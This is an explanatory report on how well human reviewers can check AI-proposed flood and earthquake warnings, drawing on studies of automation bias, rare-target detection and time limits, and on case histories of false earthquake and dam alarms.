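A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors in tasks that came right after one whose code had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, and some tasks were much harder than others, but the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. Staff at an emergency office may likewise check everything in the week after a missed flood, then relax after the first uneventful storm.

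People also overlook mistakes in text. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They caught omissions at about the same rate as false statements. In a drafted alert, an omission can be as serious as a false statement. The AI's version of the San Juan River alert left out the recreational vehicles, and an official checking it only from memory might not have noticed.

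Experts are somewhat better at catching large mistakes than small ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's scores for teaching videos and caught 29 per cent of the smallest planted errors and 55 per cent of the largest, while wrongly objecting to 10 per cent of the correct scores. Reviewers are therefore more likely to catch a model that puts a flood in the wrong county than one that predicts the water level half a metre too low, though half a metre may determine whether the water enters a house.

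None of these experiments put the reviewer under serious time pressure. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, came closer with workshops that gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. The workshops collected opinions about the work and did not measure how many marking errors people found.

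AI agents that carry out many steps add to the reviewer's load by repeatedly asking for permission to continue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. A warning officer who has approved thirty requests to fetch rainfall data may then approve a request to send an alert without reading it carefully.

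### Watching for something that almost never happens

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it also occurs among trained radiologists and airport baggage screeners.

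When a supplier improves an AI system so that it misses fewer floods, the remaining misses become rarer and probably harder for a reviewer to find. In the county example, only about 1 in 470 of the situations that the AI did not flag was a flood, so the assumption that the reviewer would find half of these floods may have been too optimistic.

Boredom may explain much of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls over 1,420 screens and regularly asked whether their minds had wandered. Targets appeared on 10 per cent of screens for some participants and 50 per cent for others. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between the two groups. If that also holds at a warning desk, telling people to concentrate is unlikely to help for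 long, and shorter shifts or more varied work might help more.

Several remedies for missing rare targets have failed in the laboratory, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet searched. Adding known targets works better. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 50 students search 250 screens mixed with 50 extra screens containing known targets, and showed them where each known target was after they answered. The students found more of the real targets than they did without the extra screens, with no more false alarms. Another 52 students did the extra screens in a single batch, with targets on half of them, and improved by a similar amount.

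When participants searched for two different letters, the extra screens helped mainly with whichever letter appeared on them more often. Practice cases of ordinary river floods might therefore do little to help an agency's reviewers spot a different hazard, such as a failing dam. Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets improved detection but also raised false alarms, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found no improvement in sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

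Airports already insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage and tell the screener immediately afterwards. Inserting fake floods at a live warning desk would be riskier. Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018 went out during an unannounced drill, and the employee who sent it said he believed the attack was real. An agency would need to prevent reviewers from sending practice warnings to the public.

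### Losing the skill to judge

A forecaster who has let the AI rank every storm for three years may be slow to read the radar herself on the night the system fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The operator gets less practice as the machine does more, yet she has to take over in the cases it can't handle. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents create the same problem, but they cite other people's studies and present no new measurements.

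Some of the best direct evidence on whether using AI weakens people's unaided performance comes from colonoscopy. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI before and after the centres introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after it. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. If the AI was responsible, the doctors' unaided performance declined within months of its introduction.

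Skill loss is probably a greater danger for national weather services than for small counties. Forecasters at national centres have years of expertise to lose, whereas many county officials have sent at most one real alert in their careers and have had little chance to develop the skill. If the AI takes over the few routine warnings they could have learned from, they may never develop it.

### Rejecting good advice after a mistake

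Suppose an AI proposes an evacuation in March, the county orders it, and the river doesn't flood. In April the AI proposes another evacuation, but the reviewer, who took the angry phone calls after the first one, blocks it, and the river floods.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to choose between relying on a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, for example about how well students would do in business school. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform the person. People seemed to lose confidence in the model more quickly than in a human forecaster who made similar mistakes.

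In warning work, reviewers will see such mistakes almost immediately. About 73 per cent of the flags in the county example were false. If flags arrive independently, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one of the first three will be a false alarm, even though the system is working as designed. A reviewer who expects the AI to be right most of the time will conclude that it is broken. She may cope better if the supplier tells her beforehand that roughly three in four flags will be false, and explains why flags are still worth acting on.

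Scepticism after an error is sometimes justified, since a system that fails twice in the same valley may have a real fault there. The coding experiment suggests that too much trust is also common. Its participants became careful after a visible error but had apparently relaxed again two tasks later. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose between a model and a human forecaster, while the programmers had to use the agent and could correct its work. In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst's team found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A reviewer can now only accept or block a proposed warning. Letting her change its boundary might make her less likely to block a good one.

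### Explanations, confidence scores and training

The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, although designers often hope that explanations will help reviewers trust an AI system appropriately. In the 2026 update, people gained more from generative AI when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). That comparison is exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in ways that also affected performance. It also measures improvement over people working alone, which is an easier standard than outperforming the AI alone.

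*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found a similar problem when it tested ways of displaying an AI agent's work. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

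An explanation seems most useful when the reviewer can check it against something else. If it reads "The gauge at the mill bridge has risen 40 centimetres in an hour", she knows whom to phone to confirm it, whereas "Heavy rain expected in the upper valley" sounds reasonable but gives her nothing specific to check. No experiment here compared these two kinds of explanation, though a test with real warning officers would cost little.

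Sterz and colleagues note that training and confidence scores have had inconsistent results. They describe a more promising variation in which the AI gives a short list of answers that contains the right one with a known probability. If the list has one entry, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from it. This has improved accuracy on certain tasks. For warnings, that probability would hold only while new storms resembled past ones, so it would be least reliable in a record flood.

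Telling people that the AI makes mistakes can reduce over-reliance if the warning is strong enough. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) told people about the downsides of relying on a tool that marks possible cancers on mammograms. A mild warning had no effect, but a stronger one with fuller instructions reduced over-reliance, including when cancers were rarer. General advice to think harder has done less well. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a trial found that teaching medical students to pause and consider alternatives, known as "cognitive forcing", did not reduce their diagnostic errors.

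### Making the reviewer judge first

The best-supported remedy is to have people form their own view before they see the AI's. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared showing the computer's marks alongside a mammogram with showing them only after participants had searched it. Showing the marks afterward reduced misses overall and did not increase false alarms. When Kunar let participants choose whether to consult the marks, few did.

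Judging first can also make people too attached to their own answer. In *EduPanel*, experts revised 21 per cent of their ratings when the AI's score contained a planted error and 17 per cent when it was correct, so the AI seldom misled or helped them. If reviewers at an agency did the same, and its AI was much better than its staff, the agency would lose most of the AI's benefit.

Veto-only review also makes independent judgement difficult, because the reviewer sees only cases the AI has flagged. Even if the proposed warning is hidden, she can tell that the system didn't rate the case as safe. To get an independent judgement, the agency would have to mix in unflagged cases. Adding one for every flagged case would raise the county reviewer's load from 67 cases to 134, and she would still see only a small fraction of the unflagged cases, which is where any missed floods would be.

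Independent judgement also takes time. In the fast river example, if the emergency manager spent even ten more minutes forming her own view before looking at the AI's, the warning would come too late for the family that needs 30 minutes to get out.

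## Hazards that leave no time for review

Ten more minutes of checking would hardly matter for a flood warning on a large, slow river, but even ten seconds may be too long for an earthquake warning. An agency therefore needs to work out first how much time a reviewer can have, and then how good the reviewer is.

### How long a review may take

Let H be the time between the first detectable sign of a hazard and its arrival. Detecting the hazard takes D, delivering the message takes M, and people need A to protect themselves. The longest that review can take, R, is then

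R = H − D − M − A

If R is zero or less, any review makes the warning too late. The National Academies found that people tend to check a warning before they act on it, so A is usually longer than the protective action itself.

Earthquakes leave the least time for review. An earthquake sends out a fast, fairly weak P-wave and a slower, more destructive S-wave, and a warning has to reach people before the S-wave does. In *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025) replayed recordings of the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck Türkiye in February 2023 through software that the American warning system uses, adding realistic delays in reaching phones. The first alert would have gone out 4.6 seconds after the earthquake began, giving Gaziantep, a city of two million, about 5 seconds of warning. Dropping to the floor, taking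 cover and holding on takes a median of 9 seconds, so Gaziantep would have had too little time even without a reviewer. At a measuring station in Antakya, 133 kilometres from the epicentre, the alert would have arrived 25 seconds before the S-wave, 16 seconds more than the median time needed to take those steps.

A reviewer couldn't really use those 16 seconds, because holding the alert for Antakya would also delay it for everyone nearer the epicentre. S-waves travel at about 3.5 kilometres a second, so each second of review adds 3.5 kilometres to the radius of the zone where the alert arrives too late. In the simulation that radius was 15 to 20 kilometres. Ten seconds of review would roughly triple the radius, making the zone's area about nine times as large. A late alert can still help, since the strongest shaking in Antakya came 64 seconds after the alert would have arrived.

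Tornado warnings from the US National Weather Service have given roughly ten minutes' notice on average, though many tornadoes strike with less or none. Phone alerts take only seconds to arrive. If a family needs three minutes to wake the children and get to the basement, about seven minutes are left. A forecaster has already judged the storm before the warning goes out, so a second person could take at most those seven minutes to review it.

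Floods vary much more in how much time they leave. Carnation, Washington, lies 16 miles below a large dam, and if the dam failed, residents would have at most an hour to get out, according to the science magazine Nautilus. In Luxembourg in 2021, flooding began at least 15 hours after the first rain warning.

| Hazard | Time before it arrives | Time people need | Left for review |
|---|---|---|---|
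| Earthquake, Gaziantep | 5 seconds after the alert arrives | 9 seconds | None |
| Earthquake, Antakya | 25 seconds after the alert arrives | 9 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Tornado, American average | About 10 minutes after the warning | 3 minutes (assumed) | 7 minutes |
| Dam failure, Carnation | Up to 60 minutes | 45 minutes (assumed) | 15 minutes |
| River flood, Luxembourg | At least 15 hours after the first warning | 4 hours (assumed) | 11 hours |

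These are upper limits for a household that moves at average speed. A nursing home in Carnation might need the whole hour, and then any review would leave its residents too little time.

### When proposals arrive faster than one person can read them

The table is based on the reviewer being free when a proposal arrives. In a storm, she may be busy with other proposals, because rain that threatens one creek usually threatens nearby creeks too.

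If a reviewer needs four minutes for each proposal from the AI, she can clear 15 an hour. If 20 arrive every hour, the backlog grows by five an hour. After three hours, a new proposal joins a queue of 15 and waits an hour before she opens it.

Queues also form when she can keep up on average, because proposals come in bunches. If λ proposals arrive at random each hour, she can clear μ an hour, and some take her longer than others, standard queueing theory puts the average wait at

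λ / (μ(μ − λ)) hours

If a reviewer can handle an average of 15 proposals an hour, the average wait for review is under 3 minutes when 6 proposals arrive an hour, 16 minutes when 12 arrive and 56 minutes when 14 arrive. At 12 an hour, the reviewer is idle a fifth of the time, but the average wait is more than double the seven minutes available in a tornado. These are long-run averages, and a short storm might end before waits became that long.

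In the county example, the supplier's more sensitive setting produced two and a half times as many flags, which would quickly use up the reviewer's spare time. A storm that used to bring 6 proposals an hour would now bring about 15, the most she can handle, and the queue would keep growing.

At the Rabdan Academy panel that Khaleej Times covered, Warren Chin asked how command centres should cope when AI produces alerts faster than people can process them. Saif Al Dhaheri, who directs the UAE's national operations centre, recommended filtering the risks, automating low-level responses and giving decision-makers a clear display. These measures seem sensible, but each transfers part of the decision to software. If the AI sorts alerts by urgency and wrongly ranks a flood low, the person who is supposed to catch the mistake will see that alert last.

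### How an earthquake warning reaches a phone

Earthquake early warning is the main example of public warnings issued without human review. It detects an earthquake that has already begun, rather than predicting one, and relies on phone and internet signals travelling faster than seismic waves.

ShakeAlert, the system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington, uses the EPIC program. As Marcou and colleagues describe it, EPIC compares the latest shaking at each station with the station's longer-term average and counts a sudden jump as a trigger. Once at least four triggers fit a single earthquake, the program searches a map for the location that best explains them. It estimates the magnitude from up to four seconds of data at each station, then predicts where shaking will exceed a set threshold. It can revise its estimates every second.

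EPIC is simple automation that applies fixed rules and formulas, so engineers can trace why it sent an alert. This is much harder with a model that has learned patterns from past floods. EPIC's success is therefore weak evidence about AI, though it shows what can happen when warnings go out without human approval.

People make their main decision beforehand, when they choose the alert threshold. Seismologists grade shaking on a scale where 3 is weak, 5 is moderate and 7 is very strong. In the Türkiye simulation, alerts with a threshold of 3 or 4 reached nearly everyone who experienced shaking of 7 or more. With a threshold of 5, alerts missed 52 per cent of the people at level 7, because EPIC tends to underestimate very large earthquakes.

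A low threshold also alerts many people who feel nothing. In June 2026, people in Oakland and Berkeley received alerts for an earthquake far to the north because the minimum was set at "weak" shaking, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) explains. Officials had lowered the thresholds after the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquake, when people in Los Angeles complained that they had felt shaking but received no alert.

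### ShakeAlert's false earthquake

MyShake, California's warning app, has delivered more than 6.8 million alerts for 194 earthquakes, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *California's earthquake warning system notified over one million people*. It alerted more than a million people in northern California during the magnitude 5.6 earthquake of June 2026. The press release describes these as advance alerts but quotes the governor as saying they arrived "when shaking began". It doesn't report how many people had time to take cover.

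On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned people of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The alert reached phones in the San Francisco Bay Area, about 180 miles away. Yaareb Altaweel, a USGS geophysicist, told Reuters (in a report carried by Aletihad) that he knew of no earlier false alert like this, although the system had overestimated the size or depth of real earthquakes.

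USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) attributes the false alert to false readings from five stations. A communications fault between Reno and the processing centres corrupted the readings from three stations, a fourth had a broken seismometer, and the fifth picked up ordinary city noise. EPIC's four-station rule exists to stop one bad instrument from raising an alarm, but it protects much less well when a single fault affects three stations together. In January 2026 the USGS said it was changing how the software recognises false triggers, while keeping the alerts fast.

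A reviewer probably would not have helped, because she would have seen five stations that appeared to agree and had a few seconds to decide whether they were wrong.

The system's other recent errors were less serious or had different causes. In March 2026, it listed several small earthquakes that had not occurred, but no alarms went to phones, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). In October 2023, an automated drill alert woke people at 3.19 am instead of the planned 10.19 am because somebody had mixed up the time zones.

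### Japan's magnitude 9.9

Japan has run a public earthquake early warning system since 2007, and its errors have mostly been overestimates. In June 2024, it estimated a magnitude 6.0 earthquake on the Noto peninsula at 7.4 and warned 26 prefectures, only two of which had shaking of level 4 or more on the Japanese scale. According to NHK's *強い揺れのない地域で緊急地震速報 原因は"規模を過大推定"* (2024), the seismometers were all on one side of the earthquake and several shocks occurred almost simultaneously. The software misplaced the source by 20 kilometres and included S-waves in a calculation meant only for P-waves.

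The error of 16 October 2026 was much larger. At 12.40 pm the Japan Meteorological Agency warned a region stretching from Hokkaido to central Japan of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake, bigger than any on record. The actual earthquake was a magnitude 6.9 near Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, and nowhere in Japan shook strongly. The agency withdrew the warning after eight minutes. Part of the bullet train line between Tokyo and Osaka stopped automatically. An agency official confirmed that software had calculated and issued the warning with no human involvement, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *日本气象厅称地震乌龙警报源于防误报功能失灵*.

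The agency had fixed this kind of error after a false warning in 2020, when it set the software to ignore stations more than 700 kilometres from the estimated source. Programmers mistakenly left that rule out when they updated the system in 2022, according to The Straits Times' *Japan's false 9.9-magnitude quake alert in October caused by programming issues*, and in October the software used a station about 1,800 kilometres away. The program had also never fully included a 2023 rule that required it to use the same location for estimating the magnitude and predicting the shaking, according to Jiji Press's *緊急地震速報「震度７」誤発表、計算プログラムにミス*. The agency says it has corrected both faults.

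A seismologist watching the screen might well have caught this error. Dozens of earlier estimates had put the magnitude between about 6 and 7 before the estimate jumped to 9.9, according to UDN's *日本地震速報誤判9.9強震 手機警報大響、新幹線急停*. The earthquake was also far away, so nearly two minutes passed between its start and the warning. But software can catch such an error instantly by holding back any estimate larger than the largest earthquake on record. Limiting sudden jumps would be riskier, because large earthquakes do grow. In the Türkiye simulation, EPIC's estimate rose from 5.6 to 6.7 in eight seconds.

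The false warning also revealed a fault in alert delivery. NTT Docomo, a mobile operator, should have sent the alert to all its customers in the area, but its system failed, according to Jiji Press's *震度７の緊急地震速報取り消し*. In a real disaster, those customers would have needed another source for the warning.

A short automatic delay can sometimes catch errors that people hope a reviewer will catch. On 24 August 2026, the Institute of Care-life, a laboratory in Chengdu, alerted users to a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Sichuan that turned out to be a 4.7. The institute's estimate was 7.7 at five seconds, 6.4 at six seconds and 3.7 at seven, according to Global Times' *False alarm* (2026). Waiting two more seconds, which is too short for anyone to review an alert, would have prevented the error but added about 7 kilometres to the radius of the late zone.

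### Google's phones

Most countries cannot afford a dense network of seismometers, so Google uses people's phones to detect earthquakes. When a stationary Android phone's motion sensor picks up what may be a P-wave, the phone sends a signal and its rough location to a server. The server compares signals from many phones, estimates the earthquake's position and size, and sends a quiet "Be Aware" notice for light shaking or a loud "Take Action" alarm for stronger shaking. *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google had sent more than a billion alerts by October 2026, when it expanded the service from 98 countries and regions to over 200.

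Google's earthquake warning system has rarely issued completely false alerts. Of the first 1,279 events that triggered alerts, up to March 2024, three were not earthquakes, according to Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system*. Thunderstorms set off two of the false alerts, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once set off the third. In February 2025, the system woke people across Brazil at about 2 am with what 9to5Google called its first wide-scale false alarm, and Google switched off alerts there while it investigated.

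The worst failure of Google's earthquake alert system was a missed warning during the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye. Nearly 10 million people were within about 160 kilometres of the epicentre, but the system sent its loud alarm to only 469 of them. About half a million more received the quiet notice, and most of them were presumably asleep. TRT World's *Google admits its earthquake alert system failed to warn millions* recounts, from BBC reporting, that the system had estimated the magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. Google first said that the system had performed well. It later changed the algorithm and simulated the same earthquake, and the system produced 10 million loud alarms.

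That simulation is an easy test, because Google ran the new algorithm on the earthquake that had revealed the old one's flaws. Results since then have been encouraging. For a magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in April 2025, *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports detection in 5.31 seconds, alerts to more than 16 million users and a precision (the share of alerts that were correct) of 99 per cent. After two powerful earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026, people posted videos in which the alert sounds and the shaking starts 20 or 30 seconds later. Mostafa Mousavi, who described the videos in Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), works on the system for Google, as do most of the people who have published data on it. The videos also can't show how many people received no alert.

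Even a system this fast is often late. Among users who reported feeling an earthquake, 36 per cent had received the alert before the shaking, 28 per cent during it and 23 per cent afterwards. With a reviewer added, many of those who received the alert before the shaking would have received it during or after.

### The sirens in Carnation

On the morning of 28 July 2020, sirens sounded in Carnation and a recorded voice announced that the Tolt Dam had failed. Engineers expect such a failure to send a 30-foot wave down the valley. Collienne Becker, a resident, and her husband loaded their dogs into the car and found the road already full. She tried another direction, but a jackknifed horse trailer blocked the way, and she went home expecting to die. Then a passing driver told her it was a false alarm.

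A crew working on the Tolt River Dam's warning system set it off by accident, and the siren ran for more than 40 minutes. Seven more false alarms followed in under four years. The last, in March 2024, happened when a contractor's employee did not follow procedure during remote work on the system, according to KING 5's *Officials reveal cause of latest Tolt River Dam emergency system false alarm*. Seattle Public Utilities, which owns the dam, said the all-clear came 20 minutes later, though a resident's recording suggests it took about 26.

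Neither alarm involved AI or a mistaken forecast. A rule that a person must approve every evacuation would not have stopped them, because nobody had proposed an evacuation. But the alarms show how little protection a human on the loop can give. In 2020, according to International Business Times, the utility described the system as automated, with operators monitoring it day and night. The operators could not prevent the alarm, and many residents were on the road before anyone told them to stop.

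Residents have reacted in different ways. Becker leaves town every Wednesday, when the utility used to test the sirens, and told Nautilus that at the next alarm she would wait to find out whether it was real. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody else coming, but the director of the local senior centre thinks her staff are now better prepared. These are interviews with a few people, but an empty evacuation site is fairly direct evidence that the town had stopped responding. If the dam had failed in 2024, people who waited half an hour for confirmation would have lost half their time to evacuate.

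By November 2025 the utility had reconnected the sirens at the town's request and now planned only one audible test a year, according to the City of Carnation's *Be Dam Ready*. Carnation, which lies below the dam, had evidently had no working siren for some time before that, and this may have been the most dangerous result of the false alarms.

### Ninety seconds in the Emirates

Some officials say people can still make the decision even when time is very short. At the Rabdan Academy panel, Al Dhaheri said UAE teams often had just 90 seconds to act against missiles and drones while watching several systems at once. "People make the call," he said, with technology supporting them.

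If that is right, a trained team can make a decision in much less than the seven minutes available for an average tornado. But the account comes from the official responsible for the operations centre, and no independent review seems to have checked it. He gave no figures for how often the teams decided wrongly or late. Khaleej Times also does not make clear how many of the decisions were about warning the public and how many about shooting something down, where a mistake could kill people on the ground.

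A national centre that expects an attack has people awake, practised and watching the right screens. Kerr County had nothing like that on the night of its flood. The 90 seconds would also be too long for an earthquake, where even Antakya had only 16 seconds to spare. The UAE example is best read as an argument for staffing a warning centre properly if people are going to make its decisions.

### Why automatic evacuation is a different question

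The case for removing the reviewer is strong for earthquakes. Approval would use up most of the warning time, and the automatic systems have raised few entirely false alarms for the number of alerts they send. A more worrying weakness is that they can badly underestimate the largest earthquakes, as Google's did in Türkiye, but a reviewer could not have corrected that in time either. People still matter in designing the safeguards, checking that they still work after a software update, and cancelling false alerts quickly.

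This record does not justify automatic evacuation orders. Most people lose only a minute under a table to a false earthquake alert. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports that 79 per cent of Android users who answered a survey after getting an alert and feeling nothing still called it very helpful. A false evacuation takes several hours of each household's time and can also kill people, as the evacuation before Hurricane Rita did.

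False earthquake alarms end by themselves. If no shaking has come after a couple of minutes, people know they can leave cover. But someone fleeing a reported dam failure can't tell from a dry road that the alarm was false, because the water might be ten minutes behind, and so keeps driving until an official gives the all-clear.

Real events also test earthquake systems far more often. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years, so its engineers can find out fairly soon whether a change has helped. A county's flood model may be tested by one dangerous flood in a year, and it might take a decade for anyone to discover a serious flaw in an AI system that orders evacuations.

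Whether a check is worth its delay depends on these costs. Let p be the chance that an automatic alarm is genuine, C the cost of a false evacuation and d the extra loss that the delay causes when the alarm is genuine. If the check catches every false alarm and never blocks a real one, it is worth making when

(1 − p)C > pd

If one alarm in ten is genuine, the check is worthwhile as long as d is less than nine times C. For an earthquake, the check clearly fails this test, because C is tiny and even a short delay can make the alert useless. For a dam with an hour's warning, a two-minute call to somebody who can see the dam would probably pass, but half an hour of phone calls between offices probably would not. For slower hazards, an agency can settle much of the argument in advance by agreeing on a trigger.

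## Where human judgement improves warnings

The best case for human review is that reviewers can add information the alarm system lacks. A two-minute call to someone who can see the dam can be worth the delay for this reason. A reviewer can also remember that a hillside burned last summer or notice that a gauge has been sending the same reading for an hour, and may know which residents can't leave without help. These abilities are real, but some have much better evidence behind them than others.

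### What a phone call is worth

In the county example, a flag from the AI means a 27 per cent chance of a flood. Suppose the reviewer rings a deputy at the creek, who says the water is low. If that report is ten times as likely when no flood is coming as when one is, the chance falls to 3.5 per cent. If the deputy instead says the water is close to the bridge deck, and that report is ten times as likely when a flood is coming, the chance rises to 79 per cent.

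The cost-loss rule determines whether the reviewer should wait for the call. If a missed flood costs 20 times as much as a warning, the county should warn when the chance of a flood is above 5 per cent, so a reassuring answer would rightly stop the warning. If a missed flood costs 100 times as much, the threshold is 1 per cent and the county should warn whatever the deputy says, so the reviewer should send the warning at once and phone afterwards to find out whether to cancel it. A better witness, such as somebody upstream whose reassurance was fifty times as likely when no flood was coming as when one was, would bring the chance down to 0.7 per cent, which is low enough to stop the warning even at the 1 per cent threshold.

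Calling the deputy is especially useful when a sensor has failed, because the deputy's report doesn't depend on the sensor. If a gauge is stuck, a second model run that uses its readings will agree with the first and won't reveal the fault.

### Local knowledge

No published trial seems to have counted how often such calls correct an AI flood warning. The most striking evidence for local knowledge comes from a disaster without AI. The Indonesian island of Simeulue is close to where the December 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake began. A tsunami had devastated it in 1907, and the islanders passed down a story, *smong*, that taught them to run for the hills if the ground shook hard and the sea drew back. There was no official tsunami warning in 2004. McAdoo and colleagues (2006) reported in *Smong* that seven of about 78,000 islanders died, although the first wave reached one northern village about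 eight minutes after the shaking.

The hills on Simeulue are close to the shore, which must partly explain why so many islanders survived. Their local knowledge also helped, because their story happened to describe the kind of disaster that came. But local memory can mislead, as it may have done in Kerr County.

### Situations absent from the training data

People might also do better than AI when local conditions have changed. A model trained on rainfall and runoff from forested slopes may underestimate the danger after a wildfire, when bare ground sheds water and mud much faster. An official who knows about the fire can set a lower rainfall threshold for warnings.

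In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above from an AI weather model's training data, then had the model forecast Category 5 storms. It consistently underestimated their strength. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model did better there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. A model may therefore forecast a flood better than expected on a creek with no recorded floods, provided its training data include floods on similar creeks.

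A model can be excellent on average and still fail in some cases. McCloskey, in a student paper on severe weather, cites research in which machine-learning forecasts of severe hail were at least as good as human forecasters' over many cases. She adds that these methods have difficulty extrapolating beyond their training data and occasionally perform poorly as a result.

An AI may fail in new situations, but that doesn't mean a person will succeed. Forecasters also learn from past storms, so an unprecedented flood is new to them too. A physics-based model is often the best alternative, because the equations for moving air and water still apply when a storm breaks records. The reviewer can help by recognising that the case is unusual and switching models. She can only do that if she knows roughly what the AI was trained on, and few county managers do.

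### Forecasters and automated storm warnings

At the Hazardous Weather Testbed in Oklahoma, American forecasters try out new tools on live storms and replays of old ones. *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) describes four spring trials there between 2014 and 2017, involving 30 forecasters and 27 emergency managers. From 2015, software outlined each dangerous storm on a map, predicted its movement and gave a first estimate of the probability of severe weather. It updated this information about every two minutes for thunderstorms.

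Forecasters could write the whole forecast themselves, leave everything to the software, draw the threatened area and accept some of the software's other estimates, or change another part of the forecast while letting the software draw the area. In 2015 they wrote about 60 per cent of the forecasts by hand. In 2016 they let the software draw the area and changed another part of the forecast more than 80 per cent of the time. Their choices were more evenly spread in 2017, but this combination was still the most common.

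In 2016 and 2017, forecasters rewrote the explanatory text in more than 80 per cent of the partly automated forecasts. They changed the storm's speed and direction in 40 to 50 per cent, and its outline in only 10 to 20 per cent. They tended to leave weak storms to the software and take full control of the most dangerous ones.

Forecasters rejected the automation most clearly for tornadoes. In 2015 the software marked so many areas of rotating wind as possible tornadoes that forecasters deleted them and started again. They recommended continuing to draw tornado areas by hand, which is feasible because tornado warnings seldom come in large numbers. A related study found that when tornado warnings peaked at a local office, no more than five were in force at once in about 97 per cent of cases.

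The software also lost track of storms when they split or merged. At first forecasters took over these storms completely, which added to their workload. The researchers then gave them a way to transfer the forecast to the new outline, so they could fix the fault and hand the storm back to the software. This worked well when there were few storms, but frequent splits and mergers still created extra work.

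This kind of review was possible because the forecasters had the expertise to read the radar themselves and were free to disagree with part of a proposal without rejecting the rest. They also had enough time. In the 2014 trial, they took between 30 seconds and two minutes to produce a forecast, well within the seven minutes available for an average tornado.

The trials recorded what forecasters changed, but did not test whether the changes made the warnings better. Override rates are a poor measure of improvement because they varied considerably from year to year while the underlying thunderstorm model changed little. Karstens and colleagues attribute much of this variation to the on-screen controls. In an earlier trial they summarise, automated forecasts gave more reliable probabilities and smaller false-alarm areas than human forecasts, but scored lower on other measures of accuracy.

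In 2017, all six participating emergency managers rated the forecasters' explanatory text 10 out of 10 for importance to their decisions and ranked it above the probability. Karstens and colleagues call the forecaster's role in this irreplaceable, but they were writing before chatbots could draft such text in seconds. A person may no longer need to write the text, but a chatbot would still need to be given the forecaster's reasons for confidence or doubt.

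### Human hurricane forecasts against AI

The US National Hurricane Center publishes much better figures on accuracy. Every six hours its forecasters predict where a storm will go and how strong its winds will be, and after the season its staff compare the predictions with what happened. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers the 2025 season, the first in which the centre used AI weather models in live forecasting. Each cell in the table below gives the official forecast's average error, then that of Google DeepMind's model.

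| Forecast | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track (nautical miles) | 31.1 / 26.4 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 168.5 / 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific track (nautical miles) | 27.3 / 27.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 111.9 / 87.3 |
| Atlantic wind speed (knots) | 9.3 / 9.4 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 20.4 / 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific wind speed (knots) | 7.9 / 8.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

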